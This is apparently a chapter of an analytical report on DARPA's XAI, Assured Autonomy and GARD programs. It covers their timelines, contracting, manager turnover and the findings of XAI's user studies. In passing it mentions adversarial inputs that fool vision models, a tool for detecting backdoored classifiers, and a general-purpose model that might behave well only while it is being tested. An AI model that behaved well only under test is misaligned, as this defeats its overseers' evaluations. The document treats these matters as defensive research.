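# DARPA's AI assurance programs as evidence on government-run safety research

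## What were these programs, and what are they supposed to show?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, much of it unconnected to any stated military requirement. The department created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to Sputnik, and the agency's funding helped produce the internet, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation. Between 2017 and 2024, DARPA ran three programs on whether people can rely on machine learning: Explainable AI (XAI), Assured Autonomy, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). All three dealt with assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave correctly and safely. Engineers may gather this evidence before a system is used, while it is running, or both.

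The programs also bear on a dispute over whether government agencies are a good place to do AI safety research. Some people think they are not, because their procedures are slow. Others cite DARPA as proof that they can be. Each program began with a public statement of its goals, so readers can check how soon DARPA took up a safety problem and what came of the work.

### How DARPA buys research

DARPA does no research itself. It makes awards to universities, companies and laboratories, who do the research and are known as performers. Grayson, then director of one of the agency's technical offices, wrote in his slides *DARPA's Innovation Model* (2020) that "All work is extramural". He said the agency had about 100 program managers and a budget of roughly $3.5 billion a year. In fiscal year 2020, industry received 62% of DARPA's research money, universities 18%, and other parts of the government,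 such as federal laboratories, 11%, according to *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress.

The central figure is the program manager, who designs a program, picks the teams and can redirect or end their work. Managers usually serve for three to five years. They need the agreement of their office director and DARPA's director, but the Congressional Research Service describes their influence as unusual among federal research agencies. Managers at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university science, generally inherit a program and have to rely on panels of outside reviewers, while DARPA managers can choose whether to consult reviewers.

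DARPA opens a program by publishing a broad agency announcement, which sets out the program's goals, schedule and measures and invites proposals. The work then runs in phases, each with its own targets. For example, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the announcement for the XAI program, gave teams 18 months to demonstrate their methods on problems they chose, then 30 months in which a government evaluator would test those methods on common problems. Progress against these targets helps the manager decide which teams keep their funding.

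The last stage is transition, which means handing the results to an office or company that will use and maintain them. DARPA can rarely do this alone. Its budget covers research and early technology development but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, not the later categories that pay for turning a prototype into a finished system. Another organization has to want the result enough to fund that work.

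### The three programs

XAI dealt with models whose workings their users cannot follow. People could more or less read the reasoning steps of older AI systems, but the neural networks that replaced them performed better and were harder to understand. DARPA drew up the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, lists eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. The teams worked on classifiers that pick out events of interest in images, video and other data, and on learned policies that steer simulated autonomous vehicles or play strategy games.

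DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy in August of that year. The program concerned machines that move about in the world, such as driverless vehicles and drones. Engineers had traditionally assured such machines by following strict design standards and then testing the product, assuming it would not keep learning once in service. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the program's official summary, drops that assumption and asks for "continual assurance", meaning a provisional safety case made at design time and updated through monitoring as the machine and its surroundings change. The program studied learning-enabled components, which are parts of a physical system, such as a drone's vision module, that acquire their behaviour from data. More than two years after the announcement, DARPA (2020) still described formal safety assurances as lagging behind the technology. In May 2022, the Pentagon's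 operational test office had the program listed among its projects, in DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022).

GARD was about adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. At its launch, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with visual alterations that a person would ignore, but that led a self-driving car's software to read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The broad agency announcement, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out a plan for 48 months of work from December 2019 on models that process images, audio and video. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack, because existing ones tended to stop only the attack they were designed for. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, who later managed the program, said that it had about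 15 partners and that universities did most of the work. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* records one such award, to the University of Maryland. Intel and Georgia Tech led another team, with Intel as prime contractor.

### The disagreement

One side holds that government procedure slows safety research as much as it slows capability work, meaning research that makes AI systems able to do more, because the same rules apply to both. Hiring a specialist in verification takes as long as hiring one in robotics, contracting officers apply the same regulations to testing a model as to enlarging one, and a late budget delays both kinds of work. If that is right, moving AI work into government would not give safety research time to catch up, because the gap between the two would stay the same. The gap could even widen if private companies continued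 capability work outside the government's procedures.

DARPA's legal exemptions lend this some support, since Congress would have had little reason to grant them if the ordinary rules did no harm. In 1989 Congress gave the agency "other transactions" authority, which lets it sign agreements that need not comply with the federal procurement regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress usually grants such authority because some commercial firms with advanced technology cannot or will not work under those regulations. In 1998 Congress also let DARPA hire scientists and engineers directly for limited terms, outside the normal civil-service requirements and at higher pay.

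People on the other side cite DARPA as evidence that government can fund safety research quickly, and GARD is probably their best case. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that the first academic papers on adversarial AI appeared around 2015, and that by 2017 attackers had used the technique against a company selling malware-detection software. DARPA invited proposals for GARD in February 2019. Draper also suggested that industry had done less than it might have because most commercial AI at the time was not safety-critical. Fooling a film-recommendation system, for example, was only a nuisance. On this account, DARPA was early to work on a problem that companies had little reason to pay to solve. It also did not need to abandon the ordinary rules to do so, since it issued both the XAI and GARD announcements under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for federal purchasing,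 while keeping other transactions available as one form of award.

This second argument doesn't refute the first side's claim that safety work suffers proportionally as much as capability work. A fast safety program at DARPA is consistent with that claim if DARPA is fast at everything. Refuting it would require showing that assurance programs lost less time than capability programs under the same procedures, or that some feature of safety work makes it easier to speed up. But the two sides are partly answering different questions, and for a government deciding whether to fund safety research at all, the proportion may matter less than whether the work arrives in time to be useful.

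A third view is that DARPA's record is real but does not generalise. DARPA is small, has no permanent laboratories to keep busy, and has close ties to senior defence officials, and its managers leave before they can build careers there. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA officials credited the agency's small size and flat structure with letting it avoid internal rules that slow other federal agencies. If DARPA's speed comes from this combination of features, a civilian regulator or standards body that sets up a safety program will run it at its own usual speed.

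The strength of the third view depends on which ingredient matters most, and the evidence is mixed. Congress extended the contracting exemption to the rest of the Department of Defense in 1991, so DARPA has long shared it. The direct-hiring authority is scarcer, with a ceiling that Congress raised from 100 people to 140 in 2019. Governments have also tried to copy the whole arrangement, in the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) for the intelligence agencies and in the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E). Reformers still disagree about whether such copies work. Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* put that question to Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, and also asked him whether DARPA was losing its edge.

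### Three tests

"Fast" and "successful" are too loose to settle any of this, so the chapters that follow apply the same three tests to each program.

The first is start lag, the time between a safety problem becoming known in the research literature and the start of funded work on it. The lag depends heavily on which publication counts as the first. With Draper's date of about 2015 and GARD's planned start in December 2019, it is between four and five years. His date is a recollection, and an earlier first paper would lengthen the lag. XAI's lag is even harder to determine, because the program's own announcement cites work from 1975 on explaining the decisions of AI systems, which would make the lag 42 years, and work from 2014 on visualising the layers of neural networks, which would make it three. The later date seems fairer, since the opaque models that worried DARPA were new, but a critic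 could reasonably disagree.

The second test is relevance, meaning how well a program's results applied to the AI systems people were building when it ended. The test uses the end date because a four-year program has to choose its problems at the outset, and machine learning can change a good deal in four years. It would be unfair to judge work that finished in 2021 by the systems of 2026. This test could also show whether slow procedure had tied teams to goals the field had left behind, which a program's start date cannot reveal.

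The third test is use afterwards, meaning that some office or company kept a program's output up to date and relied on it for decisions. All the programs aimed to produce something others could use. DARPA's *GARD*, the program's summary page, lists a testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a dataset and training materials, all open to outside researchers. But a tool can be free to download without anyone depending on it. The way DARPA works makes this test hard to pass. A notice in DARPA's *Our Research*, an archive of its past programs, says that once a program has ended, its staff "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work". Evidence of later use is also thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found DARPA's records of technology transfer too inconsistent to support a reliable overall success rate, according to the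 Congressional Research Service.

A program can pass one of these tests and fail another. If DARPA funded work promptly but nobody later used it, that would be evidence that DARPA can write contracts quickly, a much weaker claim than the second side wants to make.

### What "safety" covers here

These programs studied explanation, robustness and verification (checking, by mathematical proof where possible, that a system stays within stated limits). The systems were narrow, each built for a particular job such as recognising objects or steering a vehicle. DARPA used the word "safety" freely about this work, which may mislead readers familiar with current debates about AI. Much of the concern in those debates is about alignment, meaning whether a general-purpose model, such as those behind today's chatbots and software agents, has aims that match what its developers and users intend.

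Assurance research of this kind differs from safety research on general-purpose models mostly in what the researchers can take for granted. Everyone agrees what a stop sign is and what a car should do on seeing one, so assurance means finding out whether the system does it reliably, including when somebody is trying to fool it. The right behaviour for a general-purpose model is often hard to write down, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. None of the three programs set out to deal with these problems. The GARD announcement placed "agent models" and AI strategy out of scope, as broad problems better left to other programs, although it did allow proposals on defending systems with substantial autonomy.

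So the programs are better evidence about how government runs research than about which techniques work. The time it took to write an announcement, choose teams and find a user for the results is informative about government alignment research, which would involve much the same offices and rules. But whether a defence against altered images worked has little bearing on whether a method for shaping a model's aims would work.

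Even the administrative lesson needs some care, because DARPA's method depends on targets that a manager can set in advance. For GARD, the target could be the share of lost accuracy that a defence restored. It is unclear what the equivalent number would be for a model's aims, and without one a program manager would have less basis for deciding which teams to drop. XAI comes closest to the alignment problem, since the goals Gunning and Aha list for it include helping users understand how a system will behave in future. But they had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst sorting through video, who already knew what the system was for.

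## How does DARPA start, staff and end a program?

All three assurance programs came from DARPA's Information Innovation Office and ran in much the same way. DARPA hired a manager for a fixed term, the manager argued for a program, teams competed for the work, and the funding had an end date from the start. Work began eight to ten months after the public announcement, which is fairly quick but not clearly quicker than ordinary research funding. At least some of the teams worked under ordinary contracts. DARPA differs more from ordinary funders in what it does before the announcement and after the award.

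### Hiring a manager

A 1998 hiring law lets DARPA skip the civil-service rules on how agencies advertise a post, rank applicants and set pay. Appointments under that law last up to four years, with a possible two-year extension. The terms can be flexible. *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a set of DARPA slides for prospective performers, introduced a manager named Byron Cook, who had started the week before and was giving DARPA 20% of his time while working for Amazon.

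The time the law saves is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how long the same hire would have taken under the usual rules. The fixed terms may matter more than the quick appointments. DARPA has about 100 managers who each stay three to five years, so it has to replace roughly 20 to 33 of them every year, and each replacement can bring in a subject the agency was not funding. An agency with permanent staff would have fewer openings, so a new problem, such as adversarial inputs, would more often have to wait until someone already there took an interest.

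Fixed terms bring in people with recent technical experience, but many of them already know how DARPA works. The office introduced five managers at that 2024 event. One of them, David Dewhurst, had advised another DARPA office as a support contractor. Stephen Kuhn had worked on several DARPA programs, and Derek Bernsen had been at the agency for almost two years before he became a manager. David Gunning, who created XAI, was a DARPA manager three times.

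### Making the case

To win approval for a program, a new manager builds a case around eight questions known as the Heilmeier Catechism, after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. Paraphrased from the list that DARPA gives prospective performers, they are:

1. What is the goal, in plain language?
2. How do people handle the problem now, and where does current practice fall short?
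3. What is the new idea, and why might it work?
4. Who would benefit from success, and by how much?
5. What could go wrong?
6. How much money does the program need?
7. How many years will the work last?
8. Which "exams", halfway through and at the end, would show that the program is succeeding?

The plan Sandeep Neema, the first manager of Assured Autonomy, presented for DARPA in August 2017 shows what the answers can look like. He described current practice by citing a RAND Corporation estimate that conventional testing of driverless vehicles would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. For the exams, he offered illustrative targets that became harder in each phase. For example, software that monitored a vehicle for unsafe behaviour could add 50% overhead in the first phase, but only 10% by the third.

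DARPA spent about a year on this stage for XAI, surveying researchers and comparing possible strategies before it announced the program in August 2016. The intervals in the table below start at the announcement, so they exclude that year.

### From announcement to award

The announcement opens a competition, although interested teams often hear about it earlier. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that DARPA described GARD in a special notice on 24 January 2019. DARPA held a briefing for possible bidders on 6 February and published the full announcement on 12 February. Teams then had two weeks to send a short abstract and 58 days to send a full proposal. An abstract lets DARPA discourage an unpromising idea before a team spends weeks on a full proposal. For Assured Autonomy, DARPA amended its notice to clarify that teams could submit a full proposal whatever feedback they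 received.

The table gives the main dates. GARD's start date is the one DARPA told teams to assume when they priced their proposals. XAI's is the nominal date from its announcement, and work began that month. Assured Autonomy's is the date of Vanderbilt University's contract, one of the program's first.

| | XAI | Assured Autonomy | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 10 August 2016 | 18 August 2017 | 12 February 2019 |
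| Proposals due | 1 November 2016 | 19 October 2017 | 11 April 2019 |
| Start of work | 1 May 2017 | 26 April 2018 | 1 December 2019 (planned) |
| Announcement to deadline | 83 days | 62 days | 58 days |
| Deadline to start | 181 days | 189 days | 234 days |
| Announcement to start | 264 days | 251 days | 292 days |
| Planned phases, in months | 18, 30 | 18, 15, 15 | 12, 18, 18 |
| Planned end | April 2021 | April 2022 | November 2023 |
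| Actual end | 2021 | Two contracts extended to August and September 2024 | Still wrapping up in March 2024 |
| First manager | David Gunning | Sandeep Neema | Hava Siegelmann |
| Later manager | Matt Turek, from 2019 | William Martin, by May 2022 | Bruce Draper, by May 2022 |

In all three programs, the longest wait came after the proposal deadline, while DARPA chose among the proposals and contracting officers negotiated the awards. In Assured Autonomy, SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, reported its award on 1 March 2018, a little over four months after proposals were due (SAIL 2018). Vanderbilt's contract began eight weeks later. If these two cases are typical, DARPA needed about four months to choose teams and up to two more to complete the paperwork.

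The contracts were conventional. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists awards to Vanderbilt and to HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, from the same competition, which drew 34 bidders. Vanderbilt received a standard cost contract, under which the government pays allowable costs. HRL received a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which adds a set fee. The Air Force Research Laboratory handled the contracting for both. The two teams started about six months after the deadline, without DARPA using its "other transactions" authority for either.

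That authority probably matters more to companies that rarely work for the government. DARPA tells prospective bidders that under an other transaction, a commercial company can keep its internal business processes and negotiate most of the terms. For a prototype agreement, however, the team must either include a participant with less than $50 million in defence contracts over the past year or pay a third of the costs. A university that already has a government contracts office has less to gain.

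The ordinary rules also allow some speed. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has a separate procedure for research announcements that lets reviewers judge each proposal on its merits without ranking it against the others. In the GARD announcement, DARPA reserved the right to make awards without discussions, to fund only part of a proposal, and to drop a team that failed to supply information in time. Other defence research offices can use the same procedure.

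The National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, aims to tell most applicants its decision within about six months of the deadline. The DARPA programs took six to eight months to get from the deadline to the start of work, or its planned start. This comparison somewhat understates DARPA's speed, because the National Science Foundation's target excludes the time needed to set up a grant. DARPA's awards were also large, with Vanderbilt's initially worth $7.2 million. Even so, DARPA's advantage at this stage looks more like weeks or a couple of months than years. A proper comparison would match awards of similar size and type from other defence offices.

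GARD's start lag was four to five years, of which less than ten months fell between the announcement and the planned start. For XAI, that period was less than nine months of a lag of about three years, counted from the later of its two possible starting points. Even if DARPA had signed contracts on the day it announced these programs, most of the lag would have remained.

Most of the delay came before DARPA had asked for proposals, when a manager had yet to take up the problem or was still working out what to do about it. This weakens the argument that purchasing rules hold safety research back, at least in these cases. One could fairly count slow hiring as procedure too, since a program can't begin before the person who would propose it arrives, but then hiring would be the first procedure to fix.

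### Reviews and the end date

Once work starts, DARPA checks on the teams often. For XAI, DARPA planned three program reviews in the first year and one in each of the next three, and told teams to expect a site visit at least once a year. GARD's teams had evaluations twice a year and a monthly call with the program manager. DARPA also barred any team building GARD's defences from building the testbed used to evaluate them.

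Phases make it easy to stop. DARPA can write a contract so that later phases are options, and a manager who is unhappy with a team can then decline the next option instead of terminating the contract midway. In a more recent announcement, DARPA made second-phase awards depend on first-phase results and available money. The government may also have declined options in HRL's contract, which finished with about $1.5 million unused. HigherGov describes an unused balance as typically a sign of options that the government did not take up.

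Not all of the work ended on schedule. XAI finished in 2021, as planned. Assured Autonomy began on schedule, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (January 2020) reported that the 18-month first phase had recently ended, in line with the original plan. But the Vanderbilt and HRL contracts, due to end in April and May 2022, ran to August and September 2024.

It's hard to say how much of this was delay. The government raised the ceiling on Vanderbilt's contract by 38% and on HRL's by 27%, so the teams may have taken on extra work. COVID-19 may also have contributed, since about 10% of Vanderbilt's funding came from pandemic emergency laws.

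GARD seems to have overrun by less. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was wrapping up. If GARD started in December 2019, its 48 months would have ended in November 2023, only two months into fiscal year 2024.

### When the manager leaves

All three programs changed managers before they ended. Turek joined DARPA in July 2018 and took over XAI from Gunning the following year, about halfway through. The other two changes are harder to date. Siegelmann was GARD's manager when it opened in February 2019, and Neema was still running Assured Autonomy in January 2020. By 9 May 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office listed Draper as the lead for GARD and Martin as the lead for Assured Autonomy, both under DARPA's sponsorship. Assured Autonomy's original 48 months had just run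 out, so Martin was by then running an extension.

GARD may have changed program managers again. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) attributed a description of the program to Alvaro Velasquez, but called him only "a program manager at the agency". The article is weak evidence for a second change because it also dated GARD's announcement to January 2022, almost three years after DARPA had invited proposals.

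Some turnover was almost inevitable. A manager who spends a year designing a program, waits nine months for work to begin and then stays for all 48 months needs to serve five years and nine months, longer than most managers do. Anyone who starts a four-year program at DARPA will therefore probably hand it to somebody else, unless they arrive with the design largely finished.

Changing managers partway through a program has advantages. The second manager may know parts of the field that barely existed when the first one wrote the plan, and it is easier to cut a weak project that somebody else chose. But the person who promised the results is no longer there to answer for them. The new manager also has to learn why the teams made their choices, and may prefer to work on a program of their own.

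These three programs don't show which effect is larger. XAI changed managers at its midpoint and still finished in its planned year. Assured Autonomy met its first milestone under its original manager and overran later, but its later phases coincided with the pandemic.

DARPA has ways to limit the damage from staff turnover. Some people stay by changing jobs. Turek had become deputy director of the Information Innovation Office by March 2024, when he spoke publicly about GARD's tools going to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). He was still there that November, more than six years after he joined DARPA. Support contractors can also work across programs, and at least one advised on both XAI and GARD. XAI's evaluators worked for the Naval Research Laboratory, so their jobs did not depend on a DARPA term.

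The loss of continuity is probably most harmful when a program needs to find a user. Military acquisition offices have to budget three years ahead, so research programs have to plan for transition before the technology exists, as DARPA acknowledges. A four-year program has to find a willing office in about its first year for that office's money to be ready at the end. The manager who makes that agreement will often have left before there is anything to hand over.

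### What studies of managers can show

The best-known academic study of DARPA's managers is Erica Fuchs's 2010 case study of the agency in *Research Policy*, based mainly on interviews and documents. She found that managers kept in close touch with researchers, noticed similar ideas emerging in separate places, brought those researchers together and funded competing approaches, rather than simply picking winning technologies.

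If Fuchs is right, turnover hurts a program in a way its schedule doesn't show, because the manager's contacts leave too. But a successor brings different contacts, which could be valuable in a fast-changing field. Assurance work draws on people who don't always meet, such as control engineers and machine-learning researchers, so a manager who can bring them together may be especially useful.

A case study can explain how managers work, but it can't show whether their fixed terms make research faster or better. Testing that would require a comparison group of permanent managers with similar problems and budgets, and none exists for these programs. Comparing DARPA with the National Science Foundation doesn't solve the problem, because the two also differ in their purpose, their use of outside reviewers and the kind of research they fund, any of which could explain a difference in speed.

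It would also help to know which ideas DARPA turned down. Funded programs are easy to study, but a proposal that failed to convince the director usually leaves little public trace. If assurance proposals failed more often than others because their "exams" were harder to define, the dates of the funded programs would not show it.

### Changes since 2025

Federal hiring and contracting policy has changed since these programs ended. President Trump froze federal civilian hiring in January 2025, with an exemption for national security positions, and in April he ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Neither order could repeal DARPA's special hiring authority, which is set by statute. Both came too late to affect the dates in the table, but they could affect a program that starts now.

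By spring 2025, DARPA had not changed how long it gives teams to write proposals. It opened SABER, a program on AI in military systems, on 12 March and set a deadline of 6 May, 55 days later (DARPA, 2025). It had also allowed 55 days in 2022 for another assurance program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (DARPA, 2022). If the new rules have slowed DARPA down, the effect is more likely to appear in hiring and contract negotiations, which took far longer than proposal writing even before 2025.

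## What did the Explainable AI program try, and what did it find?

XAI was meant to help people who depend on an AI system judge when to trust it. Its teams built many explanation methods, tested them on thousands of people, and learned much about how to run such tests. Whether explanations improve people's decisions is less certain. Reviews published since the program ended have found small benefits on average, but in some studies explanations made people more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

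### Three routes to an explanation

In the program's announcement, DARPA described three strategies and left teams free to combine them or propose something else.

One strategy was to build models that people can read directly. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of questions that a user can follow. DARPA also pointed to Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules learned from data. The University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of models that includes decision trees and used it to recognise activities in cooking videos. According to Gunning and Aha, the university's interface let users debug the model and suggest alternative explanations.

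Another strategy, which DARPA called "deep explanation", kept the neural network but modified it so that it could explain its answers. By 2017, six of the eleven development teams were pursuing some form of it. Raytheon BBN, a defence contractor, matched individual neurons in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the network labelled a picture as a bicycle, the system could then report that it had detected two wheels and handlebars. A different version trains a second network to write the explanation. In a 2017 update, DARPA illustrated this with a system that identified a downy woodpecker and gave the bird's colouring and the red spot on its crown as the reasons. However, the second network may learn to write plausible reasons that the first network never used.

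The remaining strategy, "model induction", leaves the opaque model unchanged and fits a simpler one to its behaviour. DARPA's example was LIME, a system published in 2016. LIME makes many small changes to an input, such as hiding parts of a picture, and records how the model's answer changes. It then fits a simple model to those results to show which parts of the picture mattered most. This works on almost any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, but the simple model is an approximation and can misrepresent the original. Charles River Analytics, a research company, also looked partly inside the network. Its system added or removed a concept, measured the effect on the network's output, and turned the results into a written account of cause and effect. The company demonstrated this on a network that detects pedestrians.

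### The assumed trade-off

DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In 2016 the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were usually the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. A military buyer might have to give up some accuracy to get a model that its operators could understand. DARPA wanted the program to produce a range of methods so that designers could choose the balance that suited their application.

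The evidence for this trade-off was weaker than DARPA's diagrams suggested. The graph that introduced it placed about a dozen methods by accuracy and explainability, but Gunning and Aha called the graph "notional", meaning it didn't plot real measurements. Such measurements would have been difficult to make because researchers had no agreed scale for explainability.

By the end, the program's managers had partly changed their minds. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to explain itself gives it more information to learn from. For example, a network that has to name the marking that separates two bird species gets more guidance than one that learns only whether its answer was right. They cautioned that this may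 not hold in every case.

Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, is a good example. It takes an ordinary image classifier's prediction and uses an algorithm originally developed for explanation to find the part of the image that the classifier relied on. It then compares this evidence with the evidence the classifier learned to use in training, and can correct the prediction if the two don't match. Berkeley compared Guided Zoom with a conventional network on three sets of images. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from his time as the program's manager, gives the accuracy figures below. The last two columns are calculated from them.

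| Images | Conventional network | Guided Zoom | Gain, in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 2.7 | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 1.4 | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 1.4 | 11% |

The gains are modest but appear on all three sets. Turek gave no margins of error, and some of the improvement may come from having the classifier process the image a second time. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that explanation methods always reduce accuracy. It had no user participants, so it did not test whether explanations help users.

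### How DARPA planned to test explanations

DARPA told prospective bidders at an August 2016 briefing that it expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. At those rates, the eleven teams it chose would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, not counting the psychology team and the evaluation. Each development team was to have one lead in machine learning and another in human-computer interaction, because even a readable model is of little use if its display is confusing.

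The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team, which was to advise the developers and summarise research on how people explain things. The Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators were outside all of these teams, so the developers would not be the only judges of their own work.

Gunning and Aha acknowledged that an automatic score for explanations would have been convenient, but they thought an explanation had to be judged by how much it helped a person. DARPA planned five measures:

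| Measure | What the evaluator would look for |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether users rated the explanation as clear and useful |
| Mental model | Whether users understood the system's strengths and weaknesses and could predict what it would do |
| Task performance | Whether users made better decisions with the explanation |
| Trust | Whether users relied on the system when they should, and only then |
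| Correctability | Whether users could find and correct the system's errors |

Some of these measures provide stronger evidence than others. Satisfaction is weak evidence because people may like a clear explanation that is wrong. Trust is also easy to misread, since people will trust a system more if it persuades them to accept its mistakes. Task performance is closest to what a commander would care about. DARPA listed correctability as "extra credit" because it thought most machine-learning methods of the time couldn't let users correct mistakes.

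A common way to test users' mental models of an AI is to ask them to predict what it will do next and count their correct answers. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, a group centred on Oregon State University, which also led one of the XAI teams, warned that this method can give misleading results. They tried an alternative measure in a study with 69 participants to find out whom their explanations were helping and when.

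For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory asked teams to compare four conditions. In one, people used the explainable system with explanations for every decision. In another, they used the same system without explanations. A partial condition left out some of the explanations to show which features mattered. A control group used a leading system that could not produce explanations.

This design sensibly separated two effects that are easy to confuse. Turning the explainable system's explanations on and off isolates their effect on the user. Comparing the system with explanations off to the control shows whether making it explainable made it worse at its job.

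### Two changes of plan

DARPA planned to use common test problems in the second phase. It had asked bidders to suggest problems general enough for several approaches, so that each team would not end up with one tailored to its own project, and it hoped that some could grow into an open international competition. In November 2017, DARPA was still considering candidates, including answering questions about images, recognising activities in video, playing StarCraft II and controlling vehicles.

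The common problems never became the basis of the evaluation. According to Gunning and colleagues, it soon became clear that exploring varied approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable. The teams therefore kept to problems that suited their methods.

This let teams test explanations in realistic settings. Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on explaining a system that detects collapsed lungs in medical images, and Berkeley worked on self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears. No single test would have suited all three projects, since a strategy game, for instance, would have shown little about whether a radiologist could understand a diagnosis.

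The change meant nobody could rank the results. If one team's explanations helped radiologists and another's did little for drivers, the difference could have come from the method, the task or the people. A Pentagon office choosing between the three strategies in 2021 would have had many examples but no direct comparison. The change also removed one way to judge which teams deserved more money.

Comparing studies has remained difficult in the wider field. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a later seminar where researchers were still trying to develop experiment designs that different groups could reuse. The Explainable AI program had been in an unusually good position to establish such designs because it had eleven funded teams and its own evaluator.

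The change counts in DARPA's favour, though, in the argument about government procedure. The agency had published a detailed plan in 2016, but its managers were still able to drop a central test from it when they thought the test no longer made sense.

DARPA also gave up on the computational model of explanation, which Gunning and colleagues called "a bridge too far". The psychology team was supposed to deliver this software after two years, then use it each year to predict how well the developers' explanations would work. A good model would have let developers discard weak explanations before paying for experiments on people.

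The team produced a descriptive model instead. In it, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which affects how well the user performs and how far they trust the system. Researchers could use it to decide what to measure at each step, but not to predict how much a particular explanation would help. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the team's publications, which continued into 2023, two years after the program ended.

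This work later led to a scorecard that ranks explanations by how much they help users reason about a system. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) traces the scorecard to discussions with XAI's developers early in the program. At the lowest of its seven levels, a system only shows which parts of the input it used, for example with a heat map over an image. At the third level it shows examples of its failures, and at the fifth it explains why they happened. At the top level, the user and the system can correct each other.

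The scorecard's creators applied it to recent research and found that many systems still offered low-level explanations. They also criticised the program's simple early model of explanation as "spoon feeding", because it left out the work users do to make sense of a system for themselves. Explanations that rank higher on the scorecard give more support for this work. The scorecard does not measure whether people then make better decisions, which only an experiment can show.

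### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to Gunning and colleagues. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the studies, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

This was a lot of testing by the standards of the field. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a keyword search to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Most researchers were therefore claiming to make AI understandable without checking whether people understood it. A keyword search will miss some studies, but it would have to miss a great many to change that conclusion.

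About 85% of the participants had no researcher guiding them, and online workers are not a close substitute for the intelligence analysts and drone operators the program was meant to serve. The large total also combines many separate experiments, so it doesn't show how reliable any one of them was.

Each study that tested people also had to pass two reviews, first by a local ethics board and then by a Defense Department office that reviewed both the study and the board's findings. Researchers who train a model on existing data and measure its accuracy usually don't need such approval. Government rules may therefore have slowed safety research more than capability work, although Gunning and colleagues did not report how long the reviews took.

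Since the teams did not share a common set of problems, the Naval Research Laboratory graded their experiments in the final year. Its explanation scoring system rated the design of each user study, including the task, the choice of users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A team could therefore score highly for a sound experiment even if it found that its explanations had no benefit.

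This was probably a good use of the evaluator's time. Many of the teams came from machine learning, where researchers can often measure progress by running a model on a standard dataset. Experiments on people need different skills. Gunning and colleagues found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, and that researchers often needed a push to work across these fields. A funder can provide that push by making such collaboration a condition of funding, as DARPA did.

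According to Turek's summary of the studies, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that did not. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases. The only source Turek cited for these findings was a May 2019 report on the first phase, so they may not fully reflect the two later rounds of evaluation.

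The Rutgers study shows why the choice of measure matters. Its system explained a diagnosis by showing radiologists similar images from its training data, chosen to teach them how the system made decisions. Turek reported that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. That is a success on the mental-model measure, because they had learned how the system behaved, but it doesn't show that they diagnosed patients more accurately. Turek didn't give the number of radiologists or the size of the difference.

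In Berkeley's driving research, users could give the system advice as written rules. Turek reported that this improved both the car's safety and users' trust far more than explanations alone did. The safety result is more valuable, because higher trust is good only if the system is trustworthy.

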